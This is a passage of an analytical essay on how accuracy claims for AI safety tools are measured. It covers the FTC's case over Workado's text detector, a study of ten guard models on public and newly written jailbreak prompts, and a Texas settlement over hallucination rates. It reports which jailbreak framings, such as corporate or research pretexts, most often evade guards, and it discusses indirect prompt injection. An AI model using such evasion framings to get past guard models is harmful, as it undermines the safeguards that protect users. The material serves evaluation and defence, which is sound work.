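The analogy with medical tests fails when someone is trying to defeat the tool. Publishing a laboratory's cut-off for CEA does not lower patients' CEA levels. Viruses do mutate in ways that make tests miss them, but the mutations are random and selection takes many infections. An attacker can read the vendor's documentation, send a hundred variants of a prompt in an afternoon and keep the one that gets through.

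A representative sample is less informative for an AI safety tool than for a medical test, because attacks are partly a response to the tool. In medicine, last year's consecutive patients are usually a fair guide to next year's. But even a perfect sample of last month's traffic measures only the tool's sensitivity to attacks on last month's version. Once attackers learn which prompts get blocked, they stop sending them, and the case mix shifts towards prompts the tool misses. Spectrum bias then returns after the study, however well the researchers chose their cases.

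Detailed reporting carries a risk for AI safety tools that it doesn't carry in medicine. A vendor who follows STARD to the letter states the tool's cut-off and describes the tool well enough for others to rebuild it, and an attacker would want to know both. Vendors should still report, because under Kerckhoffs' principle the tool should hold up even when attackers know how it works, but the risk may justify giving some details only to an independent tester.

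Neither STARD's 30 items nor the additions in STARD-AI include a description of an attacker. The closest is item 21a, on the severity of disease, which a developer could use to count disguised attacks in a test set. That count would cover only disguises that somebody has already thought of. The disguises an attacker could still invent depend on the threat model, which authors need to state separately.

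## Workado's text detector and the 98 percent claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can demand the evidence behind a software company's advertisements. In August 2025 it finalised a settlement with Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, over the claim that its AI Content Detector was 98 percent accurate. The figure came from a test on research abstracts, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing.

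### A figure from research abstracts

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado offered the detector on its website from at least November 2022, free for limited use and later at $49 a month for unlimited use. The detector coloured each sentence of a customer's text. Red meant that a sentence read as "very robotic" and was more likely to come from a machine. Marketers who used AI could find and rewrite such sentences.

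Workado advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on text from sources such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot at the time), and said its detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. The detector was an open-source model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-generated academic text, and Workado had done no training of its own. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They used no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and nothing from GPT-4, Claude or Bard.

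The students kept their test data separate from their training data and published results for several kinds of text. The complaint includes three of those results.

| Test material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic text | Accuracy | 98.3 percent |
| Non-academic text, human and AI | Accuracy (best result) | 74.5 percent |
| Non-academic text, AI only | Sensitivity | 53.2 percent |

Workado advertised the result in the first row. On the material closest to what its customers submitted, the error rate was 25.5 percent instead of 1.7 percent, or 15 times as high. The company could have learned this without running its own test, because the students had put all the results online.

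This is an extreme case of spectrum bias, because the detector was tested on an entirely different kind of writing. Abstracts follow a strict formula, and a model trained on them may learn how ChatGPT imitates that formula but little about how machines write advertisements.

Workado also stretched the result in other ways. The complaint cites no test on text from GPT-4, Claude or Bard, so the detector's accuracy on such text is unknown, though not necessarily low. The students' model sorts a text into one of two classes, while Workado's product marked individual sentences in three colours. Accuracy on abstracts doesn't show how often a sentence marked red was machine-written.

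In one advertisement, Workado boasted that its detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic", which is a false positive. The company was selling the tool both to identify who wrote a text and to judge how it sounds, and a single accuracy figure can't describe its performance at both.

### What the 53 percent measures

The FTC's April 2025 press release announcing the proposed settlement put the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content at 53 percent and attributed the figure to "independent testing". Chris Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, however, 53.2 percent is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written non-academic text that it detected. Its best accuracy on mixed non-academic text was 74.5 percent.

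If both figures come from one test set, half human and half AI, accuracy is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, so:

Specificity = 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8 percent

On 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written texts, the results would look like this:

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 532 | 42 |
| Passed | 468 | 958 |

A coin toss would flag about 500 texts in each column. The detector misses nearly as much AI text as a coin toss would, but it rarely flags human writing. About 93 percent of the texts it flags are AI-written, compared with half of those flagged by a coin toss.

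The balanced test set is an assumption, because the complaint doesn't give the mix of AI-written and human-written texts. If 30 percent of the texts were AI-written, the same two figures would give a specificity of about 84 percent. The phrase "best result" also suggests that there was more than one test, so the 53.2 percent may come from a different test than the 74.5 percent. If both figures come from the same test, specificity was at least 74.5 percent whatever the mix, because accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity.

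The FTC's comparison with a coin holds for one type of customer. The complaint applies it to a marketer who uses the detector only on AI-generated copy, to see whether anyone would notice. Every text this customer submits is AI-written, so prevalence is 100 percent and accuracy equals sensitivity. Workado sought such customers. The press release left out this condition and applied the figure to all general-purpose content.

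The difference matters because the two kinds of error hurt different people. The complaint mentions students wrongly accused of cheating and journalists whose articles get rejected. A reader who sees "53 percent accurate" will probably assume that the detector flags human writing as AI about half the time, but the calculated rate is about 4 percent, and the detector's main fault is that it misses AI text.

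Suppose an editor receives 1,000 marketing articles, and machines wrote 100 of them. At the calculated rates, the detector flags 53 of the 100 machine-written articles and 38 of the other 900. A flag is correct 58 percent of the time, which is reason to look further but not to reject an article. The editor learns very little from a pass, since 47 machine-written articles also pass.

"Independent testing" is also misleading, because most buyers would take it to mean a test by someone with no connection to the tool. The FTC's complaint calls the model's developers independent, presumably meaning independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model. Their results are still credible, partly because they published unflattering ones.

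The wrong label spread quickly. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) correctly tied the 53 percent to AI-generated non-academic text but still called it accuracy. Law firms then told clients it was the accuracy on general or non-academic content, in Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) and Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising*. Michael Atleson, a former senior attorney in the FTC's advertising division, described it the same way in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* (2025). The FTC's August press release on the final order omits the figure.

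Judged by the students' best result, 74.5 percent, Workado overstated the detector's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and the FTC's first press release understated it by about 21. The FTC didn't need the lower number to make its case against Workado, because 74.5 percent is already far below the 98.3 percent Workado claimed.

### Evidence before the claim

Under American law, the FTC can act against an advertising claim without proving that it is false. Under a policy statement that the FTC (1984) attached to an earlier decision, an objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, and the advertiser must have that basis before the advertisement runs. A company without one violates Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, even if later tests show that the claim was true. If they do, the FTC may decide that the case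 isn't worth bringing.

This rule suits claims about AI tools because outsiders often can't tell how accurate a tool is. The FTC charged that the 98 percent claim was false or misleading, or that Workado couldn't substantiate it at the time. For text from Claude or Bard, the lack of any test was enough to make the claim unsubstantiated.

How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. If an advertisement says "tests prove", the company must have tests that prove what it claims. Otherwise, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and how much evidence experts think is reasonable. The law firm Kelley Drye adds, in *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, that tests should fit the specific claim, and Workado's borrowed test did not fit its claim.

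Cost is a weak excuse for not running a suitable test. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes one built by its researchers Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas. They collected about 2,000 human passages from blogs, consumer reviews, news articles, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, and had four language models write AI versions. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of their audit, treats false positives and false negatives as separate errors for three commercial detectors and one open-source model. Workado could have run a smaller version of this test on marketing copy alone.

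### What the order requires and leaves open

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it may make claims about how well its products detect AI-generated text or images only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The company needs this evidence every time it makes a claim. The evidence must come from tests or other work that qualified people conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. It must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. Timeliness is especially important for a text detector, because a test on one year's chatbot output may not show how well the detector works on the next year's.

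The record-keeping duty is more specific. Workado must keep:

- the test protocols, with the reasons for the methods and measures;
- the test data, their sources and the share of each class;
- any account of how the processing of the test data differed from that of the training data, and of the steps taken to avoid overlap between the two;
- the reasoning for why the test data suit the expected use;
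- the statistical analyses, including confusion matrices (another name for the two-by-two table).

A separate provision requires Workado to keep tests and customer complaints that contradict a claim until five years after it last makes the claim.

This is close to a short version of STARD. The item on expected use directly addresses the fault in the 98.3 percent claim, because someone would have had to explain why research abstracts could represent marketing copy. The order requires Workado to keep these records and produce them for the FTC, but it gives customers no right to see them.

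The notice to customers also gives little information. Workado must tell its subscribers, in an email written by the FTC, that it claimed 98 percent accuracy, that the FTC found no proof for the claim, and that it will make no more accuracy claims without proof. The email includes neither the 74.5 nor the 53.2 percent figure, so subscribers don't get a better number to replace the old one. The settlement requires no payment, as Crowell & Moring point out, but each future violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. The order normally lasts 20 years.

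The order's central term remains vague. The order doesn't define accuracy, set a minimum sample size, require separate rates for the two kinds of error, or identify the profession whose standards count. Crowell & Moring advised clients that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing. The FTC has been much more exact elsewhere. Its order in *Thompson Medical Co., Inc. v. F.T.C.* (1986), a case about the pain-relief cream Aspercreme, specified at least two adequate, well-controlled, double-blind studies.

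The looser wording can reasonably be defended, because tests of AI detectors have no accepted form, as drug trials did, and a fixed test could be out of date long before 20 years had passed. But it leaves uncertainty about the next claim. Suppose Workado tested its detector on marketing copy and advertised that it "correctly clears 96 percent of human writing". The evidence might be excellent, but the advertisement would omit that the detector misses nearly half of AI text. The FTC would have to argue that the omission is misleading without a specific rule in the order to cite.

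In its *Analysis* for the public, the FTC described a duty that would have helped buyers, which was to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed order nor the final one contains this duty, yet both refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". Somebody probably cut the provision and missed the reference to it.

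The FTC received two comments on the proposed order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, supported the settlement but argued that Workado should have to submit its algorithms to independent testers, because ordinary consumers can't test an AI product (EPIC, 2025). It also wanted the FTC to call the conduct unfair as well as deceptive. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for third-party testing too, and for Workado to publish its detectors' efficacy on its website. It also wanted a notice of customers' right to cancel and reports on how the company handles their data. The FTC declined all of these requests, replying that the evidence may include independent testing and that the existing terms were adequate.

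Independent testing alone wouldn't have prevented this case. Workado took its figure from people outside the company, and nobody has alleged that they measured it wrongly. An outside laboratory that tested the model on more abstracts would have confirmed the 98 percent. To catch the problem, it would have had to test the kinds of text the advertisement covered. Publishing a description of the test data would probably have helped more, because even one line would have let a marketer see that the data didn't match the advertisement.

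### Later enforcement

Atleson says the case appears to be the first federal action over claims to detect AI output. The FTC had already challenged claims about related tools, including Evolv's weapons scanners, IntelliVision's facial recognition and the "world class AI content moderation" of the messaging app company NGL Labs. States bring similar cases, and Texas settled one with the healthcare company Pieces Technologies in 2024.

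The FTC's later AI cases seem to concern claims other than a detector's accuracy. In February 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three cases over deceptive AI marketing since April 2025, against Workado, Growth Cave and Air AI. The Growth Cave complaint included claims about the company's "AI software". In May, DLA Piper reported an action against CMG over advertising services that supposedly used voice data.

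Holland & Knight (2026) report that the FTC set aside its earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate consumer reviews, after concluding that the complaint didn't support a violation of Section 5. That case was mainly about what customers might do with the tool, so its reversal doesn't weaken the rule that Workado broke.

A policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 is also compatible with that rule. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), which opposes the statement along with other states, quotes its position that inaccurate AI outputs don't "in and of themselves" raise issues under the laws the FTC enforces. On that view, a company may sell a detector that misclassifies a quarter of texts without breaking federal consumer law, as long as it doesn't advertise the detector as 98 percent accurate.

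## Ten guard models tested on public and newly written prompts

Workado applied a sound result to the wrong kind of text. Buyers of guard models run a similar risk, because many published scores come from public prompt collections, while attackers can write their own prompts. Young (2025) tested ten guard models on both kinds of prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0 percent correctly, but managed only 33.8 percent on 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points.

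Young suspects that some guards had trained on the public prompts, and argues that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise. But the drop has other possible causes, and for some guards most of it comes from differences in the share of harmless prompts between the sets.

### Prompts, scoring and results

Young took the public prompts from four collections. TrustAIRLab and jackhhao supplied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. JailbreakBench supplied plain harmful requests, and OpenAssistant supplied 500 ordinary conversations. Young's team wrote the 145 new prompts. Of these, 47 present a harmful request as academic research and 28 present one as company business. Another 60 are split evenly among emotional pressure, direct commands to drop the rules, complicated scenarios, borderline subjects, mental health crises and openly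 dangerous requests. The last ten are harmless.

Each guard judged each prompt once. A program sorted the guard's reply into "refuse" or "allow" and compared it with the expected answer. Replies that the program couldn't interpret seem to count as errors. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly refused 49.9 percent of harmful prompts, but Young reports in one place that it allowed 12.5 percent, which leaves 37.6 percent without a readable verdict. In 11.1 percent of its replies, this guard answered the prompt as a chatbot would, sometimes writing the content it should have blocked. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6 percent of its replies.

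To calculate the confidence intervals, Young drew 1,445 results at random from the actual ones, allowing repeats, and did this 10,000 times. Each interval covers the middle 95 percent of the resulting accuracies. Qwen3Guard-8B's overall accuracy was 85.3 percent (83.4 to 87.1). With only 145 new prompts, the margin on that set is about 8 points either way, so chance could explain Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's loss of 6.5 points but not a loss of 57.2 points.

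The table covers nine guards because Young's comparison leaves out the tenth, a community version of LlamaGuard. The last two columns are calculated from Young's accuracies and prompt counts. They are ranges because Young doesn't report how each guard did on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Loss (points) | Sensitivity, public (%) | Sensitivity, new (%) |
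|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
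| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 90–91 | 29–36 |

### A hundred missing prompts

Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, but the paper gives the total as 1,445. The mistake is in the harmless prompts, which add up to 610, not the printed 510. A STARD flow diagram would have exposed it.

The published accuracies fit the smaller total of 1,445 prompts. Each guard's overall score matches its separate scores on harmful and harmless prompts if 935 were harmful and 510 harmless. The hundred harmless prompts from JailbreakBench therefore seem to have been left out of the scoring. They would have been the hardest test of false alarms, because JailbreakBench matches each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. Without them, the guards' specificity was measured almost entirely on ordinary conversation.

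### The effect of case mix

On these counts, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, or about two in five. In the new set it was 10 of 145, or about one in fifteen. Because accuracy depends on this mix, it can fall between the two sets even if the guard performs equally well on both. Suppose a guard has a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 98 percent:

| Harmless prompts | Calculation | Accuracy |
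|---|---|---|
| Two in five | 3/5 × 50 + 2/5 × 98 | 69 percent |
| One in fifteen | 14/15 × 50 + 1/15 × 98 | 53 percent |

The guard appears to score 16 points lower on new prompts, even though it catches the same share of harmful prompts and passes the same share of harmless ones.

This is roughly what happened to LlamaGuard-3-8B. It passed 97.3 percent of harmless prompts and caught about 22 percent of harmful ones. If those rates had held on both sets, its accuracy would have fallen by about 24 points. It fell by 26, so the model was about equally bad at catching old and new attacks. Case mix also accounts for about 5 of the 6.5 points that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost.

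A change in the mix of prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard-8B's result. Its sensitivity and specificity on the public set were both about 90 percent, so changing the mix would hardly move its accuracy. Its sensitivity fell to between 29 and 36 percent. WildGuard-7B and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B also lost a great deal of sensitivity.

The size of the loss is a poor way to choose a guard. A coin toss would score about 50 percent on both sets, a smaller loss than any guard in the table. A program that refused everything would score 62 percent on the public set and 93 percent on the new one. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard-8B, but it wrongly flagged 34 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 9 percent for Qwen3Guard-8B.

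### Harder cases and doubtful labels

The new prompts were probably harder. The harmful aim is explicit in JailbreakBench requests but disguised as a professional purpose in many of the new prompts. Across all the guards, the error rate was 96.8 percent on the corporate prompts and 76.6 percent on the research prompts. On JailbreakBench it ranged from 8.9 to 27.8 percent across categories. But the public jailbreaks were hard too, with error rates of 55 to 57 percent.

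A guard's sensitivity depends on the kind of attack as well as its difficulty. Jailbreaks make up 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts, and a guard that recognises plain harmful requests may miss them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that LlamaGuard flagged 97.4 percent of plain harmful requests but only 28.9 percent of jailbreaks. Missed jailbreaks probably explain much of LlamaGuard-3-8B's low sensitivity on Young's public set.

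Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. The people who labelled them agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but their agreement doesn't show that a guard should refuse the prompts. The published samples include a household safety question and requests to bend a shop's refund rules. A guard that allows these may be following its own policy correctly.

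The borderline, emotional-pressure and mental-health groups together contain 30 prompts. If all 30 labels were wrong, Qwen3Guard-8B would still have caught at most 49 of the other 105 harmful prompts, or 47 percent, which is far below 90 percent. However, a security team might ask some of the research and corporate questions too, so doubtful labels could explain more of the drop than these 30 would.

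The scoring may also have lowered Qwen3Guard-8B's results. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "controversial" category that counts as unsafe in the guard's strict mode and safe in its loose mode. Young doesn't say which mode the test used, and the choice could matter a lot for prompts written to be ambiguous. The developers' own averages have a related problem because they use the higher-scoring mode for each benchmark.

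### Contamination

Contamination is overlap between a tool's training data and the data used to test it. If a guard's training data includes a jailbreak labeled "unsafe", the guard may flag that jailbreak in a test and still miss a new one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that benchmark data most often gets into training data through web scraping, because benchmarks are posted on public pages. It lists several overlaps that researchers found by searching for shared eight-word sequences, including one between safety evaluations and WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

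Developers of attack detectors also deliberately train on public attack collections. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their detector on TrustAIRLab's jailbreaks. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists jackhhao's collection among its training data. Young's public jailbreaks came from these same two sources. Neither detector is among the ten Young tested, but these examples make contamination plausible.

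For contamination to explain the whole drop, Qwen3Guard-8B would need to have memorised about 85 percent of the harmful public prompts. This estimate assumes that it reached a sensitivity of 90 percent by getting every memorised prompt right and doing as well on the rest as on the new prompts. That much memorisation is possible, because 700 of the 800 prompts come from two collections, but nobody has shown that it happened. Young concedes that the results cannot prove contamination.

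Developers are better placed to check because they have the training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes such a check for a family of language models. The developers compared their post-training data with 30 benchmarks, shortlisted likely matches and had a judge decide whether each was a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or a harmless similarity. The 20,671 training samples they removed made up about 0.09 percent of the data but matched 6.0 percent of the benchmark questions. A search for exact copies would have missed the paraphrases and translations.

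### A design that could separate the explanations

Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would remove the effect of case mix. A tester could then separate difficulty from contamination by building four groups of harmful prompts: public and blunt, public and disguised, new and blunt, and new and disguised. The same people should label all four groups under the guard's stated policy. If the guard fails on both public and new disguised prompts, the problem is difficulty. If it does worse on new prompts that are as hard as the public ones, contamination becomes much more likely.

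A developer can go further by controlling the training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) adds a small set of test questions to language models' training data one, three or five times to simulate different degrees of contamination. A guard's developer could similarly train two copies that differ only in whether they saw the test prompts. The difference in their scores would measure the effect of having seen them.

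Fomin ran a closely related experiment with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, training simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. In ordinary cross-validation, which trains and tests on different prompts from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset after training only on the others, the AUROC fell to 0.912. This means that the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. Both procedures draw on the same pool of prompts, so the fall can't be explained by harder cases or a different mix of cases.

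Part of the reason may be that six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A classifier that recognises one of these sources can label the prompt from that alone, and a separate classifier identified the source 96.6 percent of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that this causes the gap, because removing 14 features tied to particular datasets barely changed the result. The experiment measures familiarity with a source, which is broader than memorising particular prompts. It also used small classifiers, so subtracting its 8 points from Qwen3Guard-8B's 57 wouldn't be valid.

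### A detector tested outside its scope

Neves and colleagues report an even larger collapse. They measured F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Protect AI's detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model and 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. Neves and colleagues acknowledge partial leakage in the 50 prompts, because the model that wrote them may have repeated well-known attacks. They treat the drop to 0.000 as evidence of memorisation.

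The model card suggests a simpler explanation. Protect AI built the detector for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts or alters text to make a language model do something unintended. The card states that the detector does not detect jailbreaks, and it doesn't claim that the detector catches plainly harmful requests. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests with no injected instructions, so a detector working as intended could ignore all of them and score an F1 of zero.

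Fomin's results for the same detector support this reading. It caught none of the plain harmful requests in his datasets but all the attempts to extract a secret password from a chatbot. It also caught 73.6 percent of jailbreaks, despite the disclaimer.

The detector is weak against indirect injection, where the attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads, and caught only 8.0 percent of these attacks. Protect AI reports a sensitivity of 99.74 percent on 20,000 prompts from datasets the detector had not been trained on, so a buyer could easily expect far better. Truncation may explain some of the misses, because the card's sample code cuts prompts off at 512 tokens (word fragments) and one of Fomin's datasets puts the attack at the end of the document. A customer who copied that code could have the same problem.

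The zero is also doubtful. Neves and colleagues say they tried a range of cutoffs and reported the best F1 for each detector. But half of JailbreakBench's prompts are harmful, so a cutoff low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667. The reported zero must come from a fixed cutoff or a limited range. GuardNet's best F1 on this set was 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it wrongly flagged 53 percent of harmless prompts.

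Young counts JailbreakBench as public material that guards may have trained on, while Neves and colleagues call it unseen by every detector they tested. Whether a benchmark is unseen depends on the tool's training data, so a tester has to establish it for each tool.

### Differences between domains

A guard can also do well in one domain and badly in another. In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on material from eight domains. They collected more than 150 policy documents, extracted over 1,000 rules and had language models write examples that break each rule. For each unsafe example, they made a safe counterpart on the same topic. The table gives the sensitivity, in percent, of five guards in five of the domains.

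| Guard | Cybersecurity | Finance | Law | Education | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2 | 86.2 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 31.4 | 36.0 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 69.8 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 19.0 | 7.5 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 75.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| WildGuard | 86.2 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 65.2 | 50.3 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90.0 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 84.4 | 54.6 |

LlamaGuard 3 (8B) caught 69.8 percent of unsafe cybersecurity examples but only 7.5 percent of unsafe code examples, with F1 scores of 81.6 and 13.8 out of 100. Its cybersecurity score would mislead a company choosing a guard model for a coding assistant. The newest LlamaGuard isn't the most sensitive of the three in any of these domains, so a score for one version doesn't apply to the next.

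LlamaGuard 2 had the highest sensitivity in law of all 19 guards, at 86.6 percent, but its F1 there was 62.2. A program that flagged everything in a balanced set would get 66.7. If half of the legal examples were safe, LlamaGuard 2 flagged about 92 percent of those.

These scores measure agreement with the policies that Kang and colleagues collected, and a guard's developer may never have promised to enforce a bar association's rules. A low score in law may therefore reflect a difference in scope, as it did for Protect AI's detector, but the buyer still needs to know about it.

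### Languages other than English

Comparisons between languages often change the content along with the language. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, avoided this by pairing every item in seven Southeast Asian languages with an English version. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under a curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity, where 100 is perfect. Average scores for prompts across the models they tested were 5.4 to 6.1 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest.

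The size of the drop varied widely between models. On general safety topics, Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B fell from 94.1 to 90.6 and LlamaGuard-4 from 92.6 to 84.6. The smallest PolyGuard model fell from 91.3 to 75.8, although its developers had designed it for many languages.

Subject matter seems to lower scores more than language does. On requests for content that breaks local norms or taboos, average scores were about 36 points lower than on clearer cultural prompts, even in English. Part of this gap arises because Tasawong and colleagues counted the many "sensitive" prompts in this group as safe, and AUPRC falls when unsafe items are rarer. But when they scored chatbot responses, they counted sensitive items as harmful and average scores still fell by 21 points, so the rarity of unsafe items is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

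Newer results also support testing each language separately. *Exstill* (2026), a developer's comparison of its own guards with public ones, used 72,229 items in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. Llama Guard 4 trailed the developer's larger guard by 13 to 15 F1 points in English and by more in the other languages. The items came from 21 public benchmarks. Fomin's experiment suggests that the comparison would overstate the performance of the developer's guards if they had been trained on other items from those benchmarks.

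Some guards take a written policy along with the text to judge. Pakzad (2026) reports in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that such guards gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi. A buyer who translates a tested policy therefore needs to test the guard again.

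## Pieces Technologies and what a hallucination rate measures

Guard models can disagree because their developers mean different things by "harmful". The meaning of "severe" was a similar problem for Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement in a language model's output, such as a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the patient's record. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, who enforces the state's consumer law, announced a settlement with the company over the advertised rate.

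The software is a clinical tool, not a safety tool, but its hallucination rate is a safety claim. Doctors and nurses rely on the summaries when they treat patients, so they need to know how often a dangerous error reaches them, what counts as dangerous and who counted the errors.

### The Texas settlement

At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). The attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived those hospitals. The press release gives no corrected rate, so readers can't tell how far off his office thought the figures were.

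Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate in a reply reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). It added that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products. Pieces also said that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk, so the company had spent several years building its own. Its point about the lack of a common system is fair. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* did not pool the results of the 21 sources it reviewed, partly because they defined hallucination differently.

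The settlement involved no fine. Under the terms quoted in Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), Pieces must disclose "the meaning or definition" of any metric it advertises and how it calculated that metric. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and harmful misuses of its products. These duties run through 2029, according to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024). The settlement gives buyers more information than the federal order against Workado, which requires the company to keep its evidence for the regulator.

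According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, Pieces may, instead of disclosing, hire an independent auditor whose findings support the advertised claim. This option is weaker than disclosure because a hospital could learn that the rate is correct without learning what Pieces counts as severe.

### What 1 per 100,000 would take to prove

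In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1 percent, which a bullet point at the top shortened to a "hallucination rate of <.001". By 2024 the company was advertising a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. These two figures are equal, so a reader can't use them to tell "critical" from "severe", and both are a hundred times lower than the 2023 figure. The company had said that its error rate was improving rapidly, so the change may reflect real progress. But .001 and .001% look so alike that a hospital could take them for the same claim.

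The unit also matters. In 2023 Pieces spoke of errors per summary. If the later figure counted errors per sentence, and a summary had 20 sentences, a rate of 1 per 100,000 would mean one severe error in every 5,000 summaries.

If the unit is a summary, then by the rule of three Pieces would need about 300,000 independently checked summaries with no severe error to support its claim at 95 percent confidence. A single severe error would raise that number to about 474,000. The 2023 claim would have needed only about 3,000 clean checks.

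Pieces had plenty of summaries to check, more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement, but physicians' time is much scarcer. At ten minutes per summary, 300,000 checks would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. The 300,000 figure is a minimum because summaries of the same patient aren't independent. The first million covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each, and a false diagnosis in one summary may well reappear in the next.

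The company described a method that needs less physician time to Healthcare Dive. Its system picks summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews and corrects the flagged ones. This is a sensible way to find and fix errors, but an error rate measured this way has verification bias because physicians check only the flagged summaries. If the second AI catches half of all severe hallucinations, then finding none in 300,000 summaries supports a rate of 1 in 50,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. Physicians would have to read unflagged summaries to learn what share it catches. A hospital would also need to know whether the rate counts errors before or after the physician corrects them.

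The advertised rate may have been true, but the method as described could not establish that without a separate measurement of the second AI.

### The theory of construct validity

Even with a perfect count, the errors that Pieces classed as severe might not be the ones that endanger patients. This is a question of construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the concept its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of traits that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence and anxiety.

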